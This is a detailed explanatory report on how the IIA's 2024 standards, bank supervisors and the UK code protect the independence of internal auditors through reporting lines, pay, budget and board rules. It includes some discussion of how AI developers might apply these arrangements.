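# Independence and Reporting Lines of Internal Audit: The IIA Standards and Their Application to AI Labs

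## What internal audit is and why it has two reporting lines

Internal audit is a function inside an organisation that checks whether its governance, risk management and controls work, and reports the results to the board and management. A control is any step people take to keep a risk within bounds, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, writes the profession's international standards. Because internal auditors usually work for the organisation they examine, the IIA tries to protect their judgement with two reporting lines. The head of internal audit answers to the board for what the auditors examine and conclude, and to a member of management for day-to-day administration.

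Internal auditors work in assignments called engagements. Suppose a company wants to know whether an employee could pay a supplier that does not exist. The auditors first set the criteria, such as requiring a tax number and two approvals for every new supplier. They then check the files for a sample of the year's new suppliers and record any failure to meet the criteria as a finding. They report the findings and a conclusion about the whole process, recommend repairs or agree a plan with the managers concerned, and later confirm that the managers made the changes. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call this work assurance, meaning a statement intended to increase people's confidence in what was examined. Internal auditors also give advice, for instance on the design of a payment system before it is used, as long as they don't make management's decisions.

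Readers from AI may know "internal audit" in a looser sense. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that outside corporate governance the term tends to mean any audit that an organisation's own people carry out, such as engineers testing their employer's model. That could be a one-off exercise by a team with no way to report to the board. Schuett wants the most advanced AI developers to set up the corporate kind, which is a standing team, organisationally separate from senior management, that evaluates how the company manages risk and reports its findings to the directors.

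### External auditors, risk staff and the three lines

External auditors come from an outside firm. Their best-known task is checking whether a company has prepared its annual accounts according to a recognised accounting standard, and shareholders, lenders and regulators rely on their conclusion. Internal auditors work for the board and management, and can examine anything the organisation does, from cybersecurity to hiring. They are not always employees, because a company may contract its entire internal audit function out to an accounting firm. The IIA applies the same standards to that firm's staff as to employees.

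Risk and compliance staff are harder to tell apart from internal auditors, since both spend their days looking for what might go wrong. The IIA's Three Lines Model, which in July 2020 replaced an older version called the Three Lines of Defense, sorts them by role. People in the first line make and deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. Second-line staff, such as risk managers, compliance officers and security specialists, help the first line, monitor it and challenge it. Internal auditors form the third line: they examine the work of both and stay out of the decisions of either. A chief risk officer may well have a direct line to the board, and the IIA has no objection, but it holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management" because their advice and monitoring feed into management's own decisions. According to Schuett, most listed companies have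 implemented the model, though it has critics. The IIA is still building on it, and in September 2026 issued guidance on using it alongside enterprise risk management (ERM), as Prickett (2026) reported in *IIA publishes guidance on how the Three Lines Model and ERM can...*

### Boards, audit committees and chief audit executives

A company's board is the group of directors who oversee its executives. In some countries the chief executive may sit on the board and even chair it. Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, and the audit committee oversees financial reporting, external auditors and usually internal audit. The term "chief audit executive" refers to the person who heads internal audit, whatever their job title.

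In the IIA's standards, "board" often means the audit committee in practice. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) says that heads of internal audit who report to such a committee should read the board's duties as the committee's, and that the full board would not typically take part in those discussions. IIA-Australia adds the condition that the committee's members must not belong to management.

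That condition matters because the IIA defines "board" so broadly. The term covers any "highest-level body charged with governance", including trustees and elected officials. Where an organisation has no such body, "board" refers to the head of the organisation or senior management, so internal audit's reporting line to the "board" leads to the people it audits.

### The problem the two lines are meant to solve

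In one of the IIA's examples, the chief audit executive reports administratively to the chief financial officer, who also runs treasury, the department that manages the company's cash. Treasury is one of the departments the chief audit executive has to audit. Suppose the auditors find that treasury staff have been breaking their trading limits. The finding reflects badly on an executive who may also have a say in the chief audit executive's bonus and in whether the audit team can fill its vacancies. Even without a threat, files can arrive late, the scope of the next audit can shrink, or an executive can ask the auditors to soften a paragraph. The IIA lists this sort of pressure among the possible impairments, along with budgets too small for the auditors to do what the board has asked. Schuett describes the end state as capture by senior management and counts it among the main limitations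 of internal audit.

Internal auditors should not be completely separated from management, because they need its help to do their work. They need system logs and contracts, and people who can explain them. It also helps them to hear about a reorganisation before it happens. Since they are not allowed to run the processes they audit, a finding changes nothing until a manager acts on it, and executives can easily ignore an auditor they never meet. The IIA says that "independence does not imply isolation", and that a reporting line to management gives auditors access to senior executives and the standing to challenge them.

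The IIA divides the chief audit executive's accountability into functional and administrative reporting. Suppose the chief audit executive of a software company wants to spend the spring examining how staff get access to customer data. Functional reporting is to the audit committee, which approves the annual plan that contains this audit and the budget that pays for it, receives the findings, and must authorize any appointment or removal of the chief audit executive. Administrative reporting is to the chief executive, who approves the chief audit executive's travel claims and leave, and makes sure the team has office space and follows the company's hiring procedures. A chief executive who thinks the data audit is a waste of time can tell the committee so, but cannot remove it from the plan.

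Pay and appraisal don't fit neatly into this division, because a bonus is an ordinary personnel matter but also one of the most direct ways to influence somebody. Under the 2024 standards, the board gives senior management "input" on the chief audit executive's performance evaluation and remuneration, which leaves the decisions with management. In the IIA's *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]*, a template for organisations, the board itself approves the pay and reviews the performance. An outsider can probably learn more about an auditor's position from who sets the bonus than from the words "reports functionally to the board".

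### Independence and objectivity

Auditors distinguish between independence and objectivity, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Independence means that the internal audit function's position in the organisation keeps it free from conditions that would bias its work. Objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased attitude when making judgements.

Independence and objectivity can each fail while the other holds. An auditor who ran the payroll department until March and leads an audit of payroll in June is reviewing their own work, so the IIA presumes that their objectivity is impaired, even if the function's line to the audit committee is flawless. If the finance chief can cancel any audit, the function is not independent, however objective its auditors are, because audits that would embarrass the finance chief may never begin. The Chartered IIA, the institute for the UK and Ireland,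 says the two depend on each other, because objectivity is hard to maintain without an independent position, and an independent position achieves little if the auditor is biased.

An impairment is any circumstance that weakens independence or objectivity, or appears to. Appearances matter because an audit is meant to give the board confidence. If the board suspects its auditors of going easy on the finance department, a clean report will give it little confidence, even if the report is accurate. A safeguard is a measure that limits the effect of an impairment. For example, if the chief audit executive also manages the compliance team, the board can have an outside firm audit compliance.

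Outsiders can check a good deal of an auditor's position from documents. They can read the internal audit charter, the board-approved document that states the function's mandate, position and reporting lines, and they can check the minutes to see whether the committee ever met the chief audit executive without management in the room. An auditor's attitude is harder to document, and auditors may not notice their own bias. This partly explains why so much of the argument is about reporting lines, which are only a means to objectivity. The IIA claims only that an independently positioned function "supports" objectivity, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

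### Where the standards come from and whom they bind

The internal audit profession writes its own standards, with some outside scrutiny. The IIA dates from 1941, and internal auditors have worked under its standards since 1978, according to *Tone at the Top* (2024), an IIA briefing for company directors. The IIA reported more than 245,000 members in January 2024. A board of volunteer auditors drafts the standards and releases them for public comment. A separate body, the IPPF Oversight Council, oversees this process. (The IPPF, or International Professional Practices Framework, is the IIA's name for its standards and guidance.) The council's members include outside bodies such as the World Bank, according to its *IPPFOC 2025 Annual Report*, but it reports its recommendations to the IIA's own board of directors.

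The current edition of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) sets out 15 principles and 52 standards. The IIA published it on 9 January 2024, and it took effect on 9 January 2025. Auditors could use the 2017 edition until then, according to the Standards' web page. The idea of two reporting lines predates the current edition, since the earlier text, quoted in the IIA's *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, referred to a "dual-reporting relationship".

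In principle the standards apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, but conformance is compulsory only for some. These include the IIA's members and holders of its main qualification, the Certified Internal Auditor, as the IIA's *Looking to the Future* (2018) noted of the previous edition. During consultation on the new edition, the IIA acknowledged in its *IPPF Evolution FAQ* (2023) that it can enforce the standards only against members, people who hold its credentials and candidates for them. An organisation comes under the standards when it adopts them, normally through its internal audit charter, which the IIA requires to include a commitment to follow them. A law or a regulator can also impose them.

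The IIA has little authority over directors and executives, but an auditor's independence depends in good part on them. The 2024 edition therefore lists "essential conditions", the things a board and senior management need to do for internal audit to be effective. The FAQ addresses how internal audit standards could create requirements for boards, and answers that a board which supports the purpose of internal auditing "should embrace" them. Compliance therefore depends on the board's goodwill. If an audit committee declines to meet its chief audit executive in private, the IIA cannot sanction the committee, and the chief audit executive can do little more than explain the consequences and record the refusal.

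### Four positions on the reporting line

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that an employer can put pressure on its auditor, but they disagree about where the pressure comes from. The IIA sees management as the main danger and protects against it by having the board control internal audit's mandate, its budget and the chief audit executive's employment. With that protection in place, the remaining reporting line to management can do more good than harm. This works only if the board is independent of management and pays attention.

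Bank supervisors, and the Chartered IIA in its code of practice for the UK and Ireland, accept the two reporting lines but think the administrative one still gives management too much influence over internal audit. They want firmer rules about which executive internal audit may report to and what that executive may decide.

Others distrust the board as well, because directors are responsible for the same organisation as the executives and may prefer not to have a damaging finding in writing. They think at least one reporting line has to run outside the organisation. Inspectors general of US federal agencies, for example, report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency.

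The sceptics doubt that anyone paid a salary by an organisation can be independent of it, whatever the reporting lines. If they are right, the arrangements favoured by the other three camps might reduce the resulting bias but would not remove it, and a board should give less weight to what its internal auditors tell it.

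## The case for two reporting lines as the IIA draws them

The IIA's case for two reporting lines begins with the premise that a board can supervise executives only if it learns things they might prefer not to tell it. In its guide for chief audit executives, the IIA argues that if the chief audit executive answered to management and only briefed the directors on matters of interest, the board would have "no assurance that it will receive an unbiased perspective". The IIA responds similarly to executives who want to keep some records from the auditors, saying that such a restriction may mean management is worried about a risk and doesn't want the board to find out.

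The board therefore needs control over whatever management could use to steer an audit, such as the auditors' remit, their funding and the head auditor's job. Under Domain III of the IIA's 2024 Standards, which covers the governance of internal audit, the board authorizes internal audit (Principle 6), positions it independently (Principle 7) and oversees it (Principle 8).

### Why the second line runs to the chief executive

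Auditors need rank as well as independence. A junior employee who tells the head of engineering that a control has failed will have little influence. According to the IIA's *Standard 1110*, guidance on the 2017 edition of the Standards, reporting to senior management gives the chief audit executive the necessary status and the authority to work unimpeded and raise difficult issues with other senior leaders. The IIA gives the same reasoning in the 2024 edition and also expects this reporting line to get audit results proper consideration.

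The IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive rather than the finance chief. This makes the chief audit executive's seniority clear and keeps internal audit from being part of any operation it examines, such as a finance chief's treasury department. In the 2024 edition, the IIA therefore lists it as a possible impairment when auditors give assurance on an activity run by the executive their head reports to.

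It exempts the chief executive from that item. The finance chief's departments ultimately belong to the chief executive too, but without the exemption, every audit of management in a company that followed the IIA's advice would count as potentially impaired, and the board would learn nothing from the label. The exemption also means that some of the hardest audits carry no such warning. If a chief executive overrode a safety decision, the auditor looking into it would be examining their own administrative superior. For these audits, the IIA relies on the line to the board. Chief audit executives normally discuss matters with senior management first, but the IIA expects them to go straight to the board when a sensitive matter concerns a senior manager.

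The IIA calls it "leading practice" for the chief audit executive to report to the chief executive, but does not require it. A company whose chief audit executive reports to another senior officer, such as the finance chief, can still conform if it adopts appropriate safeguards.

### Who decides what

Domain III, together with two rules on the plan and the budget from Domain IV, divides the main decisions as follows.

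| Decision | Who decides | Who gives input | Who prepares or administers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit charter | Board | Senior management, on its expectations | Chief audit executive drafts and maintains it |
| Annual audit plan and significant changes to it | Board | Board and senior management, on strategy and risks | Chief audit executive draws it up |
| Internal audit budget | Board | Senior management, on resources | Chief audit executive draws it up and seeks approval |
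| Appointment of the chief audit executive | Board authorizes it | Senior management | Senior management, through human resources |
| Removal of the chief audit executive | Board authorizes it | Senior management | Not specified |
| Chief audit executive's pay | Senior management | Board | Senior management, through human resources |
| Chief audit executive's performance review | Senior management, though the board takes part in a yearly assessment | Board | Senior management |
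| Access to records, people and premises | Board, by approving the mandate | Senior management, on the mandate | Board and senior management both work to secure it |
| Private meetings with the board | Board | Nobody | Chief audit executive normally tells management about them |

The charter matters most because the IIA defines several of the other protections by reference to it. Auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need for their mandate, which the charter records. Management may impair independence if it tries to limit the scope set out in the charter, or if it cuts the budget so far that the auditors cannot meet their responsibilities under the charter. But a board may approve a scope that covers only certain regions or divisions. If an AI lab's charter left out the research division, management could keep auditors away from research without limiting the chartered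 scope or cutting the budget.

The board authorizes the chief audit executive's appointment, but senior management can run the search and bring the board a single name. The IIA advises boards to get involved earlier, for instance by discussing the qualifications they want, and to consider reading candidates' résumés and joining the interviews. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint someone in the interim. The board's power over removal is probably more valuable, because an angry executive cannot dismiss the chief audit executive without the board's agreement.

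The division is less clear for budgets and performance reviews. Under Standard 6.3, the board approves the budget, but the IIA's advice on writing a charter lists the processes for approving internal audit's budgets among the administrative matters, next to expenses. A company could read this as letting an executive cut the budget before the audit committee sees it. The committee would then have to ask for the original figure if it wanted to know how much the auditors had requested.

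Standard 7.1 leaves the chief audit executive's performance review to management, with input from the board. Under Standard 8.3, the board assesses the effectiveness of internal audit, and management joins the board in assessing the chief audit executive each year. These arrangements can fit together if the board's assessment feeds into management's appraisal, but the Standards leave the organisation to decide how much weight to give each.

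The IIA's guidance on private meetings needs the least interpretation. The board meets the chief audit executive periodically without senior management present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. The chief audit executive should tell senior management about these conversations unless that would be inappropriate, for example because they concern wrongdoing by an executive.

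### "Must" and "essential condition"

The IIA sets obligations of different strengths. "Must" marks a requirement, and in Domain III it applies to the chief audit executive. The duties of the board and senior management are listed under "essential conditions", without a "must". A separate part of each standard then gives advice, using "should" or "may".

Standard 7.1, on independence, contains requirements, essential conditions and advice. The chief audit executive must confirm to the board at least once a year that internal audit is independent, and must report any incident that may have impaired its independence and what was done about it. They must also record the reporting lines in the charter and document any case where the organisation's governance does not support independence. The essential conditions for the board are that it sets up a direct reporting relationship with the chief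 audit executive, authorises their appointment and removal, and works with senior management to keep the auditors free from interference. The advice includes a preference for a reporting line to the chief executive.

The other standards follow the same pattern. Standard 6.1 requires the chief audit executive to give the board and management the information they need to set the mandate, and the board's approval is an essential condition. Standard 7.2 requires the chief audit executive to help the board understand what qualifications the job needs, while the board approves the role, including any duties outside auditing. Standard 8.1 requires the chief audit executive to report audit results, possible impairments and significant budget changes. If they disagree with management over an audit's scope or findings in a way that may affect internal audit's ability to do its job, they must give the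 board the facts so it can decide whether to intervene. Discussing the disagreement and supporting the chief audit executive "as necessary" are essential conditions for the board.

The audit plan is an exception. Under Standard 9.4, in Domain IV, the board "must" approve the plan and any significant changes to it, so a requirement is unmet if the board never does. Standard 10.1 requires the chief audit executive only to seek the board's approval of the budget. If the board never approves it, the chief audit executive has still met that standard by asking, and only an essential condition is missing.

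Some readers treat essential conditions as binding anyway. The accounting firm BDO concludes in *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* that organisations should consider them mandatory, because they sit inside the requirements section of each standard and are by definition essential to the purpose of internal auditing. Swale Borough Council in England told its audit committee that boards and audit committees "now have to conform" with them. This is a sensible working rule for a conscientious committee, but it overstates what the Standards require, because the IIA lets an organisation do without a condition if the chief audit executive agrees that it isn't needed.

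### When a board refuses a condition

If an audit committee decides it has no time for private meetings with the chief audit executive, the IIA first requires the chief audit executive to explain, with examples, how this could harm internal audit's work or its conformance with particular standards. The two should also discuss alternatives that might achieve the same result, such as a monthly phone call from the committee's chair without management on the line.

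If the chief audit executive accepts the alternative, internal audit can still conform with the Standards, but they must document why the parties agreed that the condition was unnecessary and what makes up for its absence. If the chief audit executive doesn't accept the committee's reasons, they may conclude that internal audit cannot conform. In that case they should record why the committee refused, share the record with the committee and senior management, and make it available to the outside assessor who reviews internal audit at least every five years.

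The IIA's wording is weaker for more serious disagreements. Chief audit executives "must" document an agreed departure but only "should" document a refusal they dispute. Standard 4.1 partly makes up for this by requiring them to document and communicate any failure to conform with a requirement, and Standard 8.3 requires them to report on conformance to the board and senior management every year.

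A bigger problem is that the board can remove the person who decides whether its excuse is good enough, and the record of the refusal goes to the directors who refused, the executives, and an assessor whose results go back to the board. A board that cares about its reputation with the assessor may well accept the condition after all, and many refusals are probably misunderstandings that a conversation can clear up. The IIA seems to expect mostly misunderstandings. Its guide has model answers for directors who worry about the extra work, and assures them that most conditions take "little or no additional time". It offers much less help to a chief audit executive whose board understands the condition and doesn't want it.

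### From "the board must" to essential conditions

The IIA originally tried to bind boards more directly. Its 2023 draft used the phrase "the board must" more than thirty times, by the count in *6 Things Every Internal Auditor Should Know About the Proposed Standards*, an article from the audit software company AuditBoard. Patricia Miller, a former chair of the IIA, co-wrote the article, according to the accounting website CAalley. The article objected that boards are not under the IIA's jurisdiction. Chief audit executives can communicate the requirements to a board but cannot dictate them, so a board that ignored them could leave its auditors in breach of their professional standards through no fault of their own.

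Many auditors made the same complaint during the public consultation, which ran from 1 March to 26 June 2023. The IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024) describes a group of respondents who wanted the IIA to remove the mandates for boards, because internal auditors cannot control what a board does. They asked the IIA to drop "must" wherever the word applied to the board and to give more of the work to chief audit executives and senior management. A second, smaller group wanted more recognition of senior management's role in governing internal audit.

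The IIA's press release *International Internal Audit Standards Board completes review of public comments* (2023) reports that between 6% and 16% of respondents disagreed with the draft on the broad questions, which all 1,612 had to answer. Disagreement was highest on Domain III, with 16% against and 72% in favour. Opposition was much stronger on the optional questions about individual principles. Of the 205 people who answered on Principle 6, about the board's authorization, 34% disagreed, the highest share for any of the fifteen principles. On Principle 8, about the board's oversight, 29% of 143 disagreed. People with a complaint are more likely to answer an optional question, so these figures probably overstate the opposition in the profession, but they do show where the critics concentrated.

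The IIA largely gave way. It turned the requirements for boards into essential conditions, made the "musts" apply to the chief audit executive instead, and added the procedure for disagreements. It also wrote essential conditions for senior management throughout Domain III. The title "Board Support" in the draft's table of contents (IIA, 2023) became "Board and Senior Management Support".

The final text also softened some of the verbs. According to BDO's summary, the draft made the board responsible for ensuring that internal audit had sufficient resources and that the safeguards on its independence worked. In the final text, the board "collaborates" with senior management on resources and "engages" with management and the chief audit executive to establish safeguards. That makes it harder to hold the board responsible if internal audit is underfunded.

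The budget rule changed for the same reason. Commenters opposed a requirement for the board to approve internal audit's budget, and the IIA replaced it with a duty to "seek" approval, explaining that the chief audit executive does not control which body approves the budget. This is true in some places, such as government departments funded through a legislature. But the chief audit executive does not control whether the board approves the audit plan either, and the IIA kept the word "must" in that requirement.

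The IIA did not consult again on the revised text, so the public never commented on the division of duties in its final form. Its Standards Board judged that there was no new content, that the Standards had not become stricter, and that no decision contradicted the majority of the comments. All 21 members voted in December 2023 to publish. The claim that there was no new content is generous, given the conditions for senior management.

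Still, the IIA's reply to its critics is reasonable. The IIA could not have enforced the draft's thirty "musts", and under the draft a board with a good alternative would have put its auditors in breach. The revised version lets such a board explain its reasons. A board with poor reasons can do the same, and the outcome then depends on whether the chief audit executive is willing to say they are poor.

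### What changed from 2017, above all on pay

Domain III alone is 22 pages long, according to BDO, compared with 25 for all of the main standards in the 2017 edition. Much of it restates older rules at greater length, but it also reverses some, most clearly on pay.

The 2017 edition explained functional reporting through a list of examples, which the IIA's *Attribute Standards* gives in full. The board approves the charter, the audit plan, the budget and resource plan, the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and the chief audit executive's remuneration. It also receives reports on internal audit's performance and asks whether anyone has inappropriately limited internal audit's scope or resources. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which matches each old rule with its closest successor, shows that most of the list survives as essential conditions. But the board no longer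 approves the chief audit executive's pay. It now provides "input to senior management", and management has a duty to ask for that input.

None of the 48 themes in the IIA's consultation report is about the chief audit executive's pay. The IIA comes closest to a justification in the guide for chief audit executives, where a hypothetical director asks why a board that rarely sees the chief audit executive should contribute to their evaluation and pay. The IIA answers that senior management determines the pay, and that the board's input reinforces internal audit's independence. It adds that if management could dismiss the chief audit executive without consulting the board, people might think the reporting line existed "in form but not substance". That is a good argument for the board's control over dismissal. Applied to pay, it seems to support the older rule, since an executive who cannot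 dismiss an auditor can still cut the auditor's bonus.

The practical loss may be smaller than the wording suggests. Approval of pay was only an example of functional reporting in 2017, so a board that left pay to management did not break a separate rule. Under the 2024 edition, a board may still be able to decide the pay itself, since the chief audit executive, the board and senior management can agree to replace an essential condition with an alternative. But the default has changed, so a chief executive who does not want the committee to set the chief audit executive's bonus can now cite the Standards, which previously supported a chief audit executive who wanted this.

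Some of the other changes loosen the requirements and some tighten them. Under the 2017 Standards, internal audit "must be free from interference" in choosing its scope, doing its work and reporting the results. The nearest equivalents that the IIA lists are mostly essential conditions, under which the board engages with senior management to prevent interference. But the yearly confirmation of independence now has to include any incidents and the response to them. Chief audit executives used to present the charter to senior management and the board for approval, with the board having final approval. Now management only contributes its expectations. The description of a damaging budget cut is also more specific. The old text, quoted in *Standards Update*, listed "resource limitations, such as funding" as a possible impairment. Under the new text, the test is whether internal audit can still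 meet its responsibilities under the charter.

### A budget cut after an unwelcome finding

Suppose an AI developer's internal auditors compare the release dates of its last ten models with the test records and find that three models were released before staff had finished the tests the company's safety policy requires. The chief audit executive reports this in March. In April the finance chief, citing savings across the company, cuts internal audit's budget by 30%. The remaining money pays for eight of the year's twelve planned audits, and the follow-up on the release tests is among the four dropped.

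By April the audit committee should already know about the finding, because under Standard 8.1 the chief audit executive must report audit results to the board as well as to management. Without that report, the committee would see only a routine saving.

The chief audit executive then has to work out how the cut affects internal audit. Nobody needs to prove that the finance chief was retaliating, because the IIA looks at the effect of a cut. Even if the savings are real, a cut may impair independence if it leaves internal audit unable to fulfil its responsibilities under the charter. The IIA's advice also treats a limit on resources as undue if it interferes with internal audit's ability to work effectively. Under Standard 8.2, the chief audit executive must judge whether the remaining resources are sufficient. If there is a shortage, they must develop a strategy for obtaining more resources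 and tell the board what the shortage means and how they will deal with it. Standard 10.1 requires them to tell the board promptly.

In practice they would probably speak to the finance chief first, since the IIA advises discussing disagreements with management so that the board gets an accurate account of both sides. If that fails, they must take the facts to the committee and report the possible impairment. A useful paper would show which four audits would be dropped and which risks would go unexamined. The IIA recommends that every proposed plan include the audits that internal audit would do next if it had more money, which gives the committee something to compare.

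The chief audit executive's best protection against a budget cut is the audit plan. Standard 8.1 requires them to report a significant revision of the budget, but reporting the revision doesn't stop it. Dropping an audit of a significant risk, however, counts as a significant change to the plan, which the board "must" approve. So the finance chief can cut the budget, but the follow-up on the release tests stays in the plan until the committee agrees to remove it. If the committee refuses, somebody has to find the money or cut another audit.

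Senior management's duties are weaker. Under the essential conditions, the finance chief and the chief executive should engage with the board to provide sufficient resources and remedy any shortage. Neither these conditions nor the "musts" oblige management to suspend the cut while the committee considers it. If the committee next meets in July, the auditors may spend three months on the smaller budget. The IIA expects directors and chief audit executives to talk between meetings, so a committee chair who is available then can shorten the delay.

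The committee approves the budget, asks management and the chief audit executive whether anyone has restricted internal audit's resources, considers the effect of the shortage and works on a remedy. It can do some of this in a private session, where the chief audit executive may feel freer to say that the cut came a month after the finding. A committee that takes these duties seriously would probably restore the money, or at least enough to pay for the follow-up.

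But it doesn't have to. When the chief audit executive and senior management disagree about resources, the IIA's guide lets the committee decide either that management should provide the money or that the committee "can live with the lower coverage of risks". Accepting the cut may be reasonable for a company in financial trouble. It may also suit directors who found the March report as awkward as the finance chief did. Either way, the committee has considered the matter and approved a budget and a shorter plan, so it appears to have met its essential conditions. If eight audits are too few to fulfil the charter, the committee can approve a narrower one, which removes the mismatch that would have counted as an impairment.

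A chief audit executive who thinks the committee has failed in its role can conclude that internal audit no longer conforms to the Standards and record this for the next outside assessor, whose review may be years away. But the committee can authorize the executive's removal, and senior management would decide their year-end bonus.

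## The case for stricter rules, made by bank supervisors and the UK code

Bank supervisors, the officials who inspect banks on the public's behalf, want tighter rules than the IIA's and a check by somebody with the power to act, so that a chief audit executive's protection does not depend on the board's goodwill. They also cannot test every control in a large bank, so they need to know how far to trust the bank's own auditors. The Chartered IIA's code for the UK and Ireland tightens the rules too, mostly by giving decisions to the chair of the audit committee, but it relies on companies to adopt it.

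### What the Basel Committee expects of a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together supervisors from the main financial centres. Its *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) sets out 20 principles on what supervisors should expect of internal audit and what they should do if a bank falls short. The Committee published this consolidated text on 1 January 2026, though much of it dates from 2012. The principles are guidelines, and the Committee monitors whether its members adopt its standards but not its guidelines, so the principles' force depends on each country's supervisor.

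The Basel Committee encourages bank auditors to follow the IIA's standards, but goes further on scope and budget. Every activity of the bank falls within internal audit's scope, so a board cannot use a narrow charter to keep auditors away from the trading desk. The board's approval of the audit plan also "implies that an appropriate budget will be available", so a finance chief who cut the auditors' budget by 30% mid-year would be undermining a plan the board had already approved. The audit committee could still agree to a shorter plan, because auditors don't have to examine everything every year, but it could not narrow the charter to fit the smaller budget.

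Banks also need a permanent internal audit function of a size that suits their operations. A board cannot close the department in a lean year and reopen it later. The IIA lets a company outsource the whole function, but the Committee recommends that large banks use their own staff and hire outsiders only for limited tasks.

The Committee wants banks to set auditors' pay independently of the business lines and second-line functions they audit, but it doesn't specify who should decide it. A bank could arguably comply even if its chief executive set the chief audit executive's bonus, although supervisors are supposed to look at the pay structure when they assess internal audit.

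Auditors who examine the same department year after year may stop questioning what they see. The Committee therefore recommends that a bank rotate them between assignments when it can do so without losing expertise. Banks may also move people between internal audit and other departments, but someone who joins from the lending department should not audit lending until a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period has passed.

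The chief audit executive should also tell the board about any significant disagreement between risk managers and senior management that the risk managers haven't reported themselves. For example, a bank's risk managers may believe that its property loans could lose twice as much as senior management thinks, but find it hard to bypass the executives they work with and tell the directors. The auditors don't need to decide who is right. The same duty would suit an AI developer whose safety staff and executives disagree about how dangerous a model is, since the directors might otherwise hear only the executives' estimate.

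The IIA's Standards have no equivalent of the bank supervisor's role. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, supervisors regularly meet a bank's internal auditors to discuss their findings and plans, and decide case by case whether senior management should attend. They can also ask for audit reports. The bank should tell its supervisor promptly when it appoints a new chief audit executive. It should also report when one leaves and in what circumstances, and the supervisor should consider meeting that person to hear the reasons. If a board and chief executive agree to remove a chief audit executive they find troublesome, the supervisor may therefore hear that person's account.

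Supervisors who find weaknesses in internal audit should report them to the board and require it to fix them. If they judge the function inadequate, they should demand a written plan, and can reject it if it falls short. They can set a deadline, require progress reports and take formal action, sometimes in public. They may also conclude that the bank is riskier than they had thought. A bank's directors have more to fear from these measures than directors of most companies have from a poor assessment under the IIA's Standards.

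### The US rules on reporting lines

The Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies took a stricter position on the administrative reporting line in 2003. Their joint *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Interagency Policy Statement* describes an ideal in which the head of internal audit reports "directly and solely" to the audit committee, even on budgets, appraisals and pay. A board that chooses the second-best option, two reporting lines, should weigh the risk to independence against the lighter administrative burden, and the audit committee should document how it considered that risk.

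The agencies would ideally exclude finance chiefs from overseeing internal audit, even administratively. If there has to be an administrative line, they prefer that it run to the chief executive, as the IIA does. This makes it difficult to audit the chief executive's own decisions, a problem the IIA's approach shares and a single line to the committee avoids. In their comparison, the agencies list saving administrative work as the only benefit of an administrative line. The IIA would add that it gives internal audit rank and everyday access to information, which a committee that meets every few months cannot easily provide.

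After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, usually known as SR 13-1, set stricter terms for the two-line arrangement. Its cover letter, *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013), limits the policy to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. The audit committee approves the chief audit executive's hiring, yearly evaluation and pay. If the administrative line runs to anyone other than the chief executive, the committee should document its reasons and the controls that protect the auditor's objectivity. At least once a year, the committee should also assess whether the arrangement unduly influences the auditor. Auditors who come from elsewhere in the bank should not audit their old activities during their first year.

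The Federal Reserve has been stricter than the IIA on pay and appraisal since the 2024 Standards. Its guidance, SR 13-1, also makes a budget cut harder to hide, because the audit committee should receive reports of significant changes in audit staffing and of any high-risk audit that the function has deferred or cancelled.

Federal Reserve examiners judge whether a bank's internal audit function is effective. If it doesn't follow the guidance in SR 13-1, they generally judge it ineffective, and then they don't rely on its work. If they judge it effective, they may reduce or drop their own tests in areas the auditors have recently covered. The prospect of fewer tests gives banks a reason to want strong internal audit even if their directors don't care much about independence. The Federal Reserve revised SR 13-1 in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

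Large national banks also face rules from their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC began a programme of "heightened expectations" for large institutions in 2010 and formalised it as guidelines in 2014, according to an OCC (2025) bulletin. The guidelines, in Appendix D to 12 CFR 30, apply to banks with average assets of $50 billion or more. They set minimum standards for a bank's risk governance framework and for the board's oversight of it. The framework must be in writing and define the roles of front-line units, independent risk managers and internal audit, according to the OCC's (2025) proposal to amend the guidelines.

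### The chair's powers under the UK code

The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025) covers private companies and charities as well as financial firms, if they have an internal audit function and an audit committee of independent non-executive directors, or an equivalent. That makes it the easiest of the stricter texts for an AI developer to adopt. Companies should apply it alongside the IIA's Standards, in proportion to their size and complexity.

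Under the UK code, the chief audit executive reports primarily to the chair of the audit committee. The chair appoints them, decides when to remove them, sets their objectives and appraises them at least once a year, taking the chief executive's views into account. The chair also recommends their pay to the remuneration committee, the board committee that deals with executives' pay. That pay should not depend directly or exclusively on the organisation's short-term performance. The code therefore reverses the roles that the IIA gives to management and the board in pay and appraisal.

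Giving the chair so much power makes it clear who is responsible, but it also creates a single point of failure. If the chair is an old friend of the chief executive, a friend of the chief executive controls the auditor's job and has the main say on the auditor's pay. The other members still have some power, because the committee as a whole approves the audit plan and budget and evaluates the function.

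A chief audit executive who stays for many years may grow close to senior managers or become reluctant to criticise controls they once approved. After seven years, the committee should therefore explicitly discuss each year the chair's assessment of the executive's independence and objectivity, but it doesn't have to replace them. A fixed term would deal with overfamiliarity more reliably, but the company would lose an experienced auditor, and the auditor might spend the last year or two trying to please a potential next employer.

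The code treats the administrative reporting line as optional. If a financial firm has one, it should run to the chief executive. Other organisations may choose a different senior manager who protects internal audit's independence, provided the chair agrees. The code covers auditors' rank and access to information separately. The chief audit executive should normally be at the level of the executive committee, the company's group of top managers, and internal audit should have the right to attend and observe that committee's meetings and read its papers. This weakens the IIA's main argument for the administrative line, since a company can give auditors this rank and access whoever they report to administratively.

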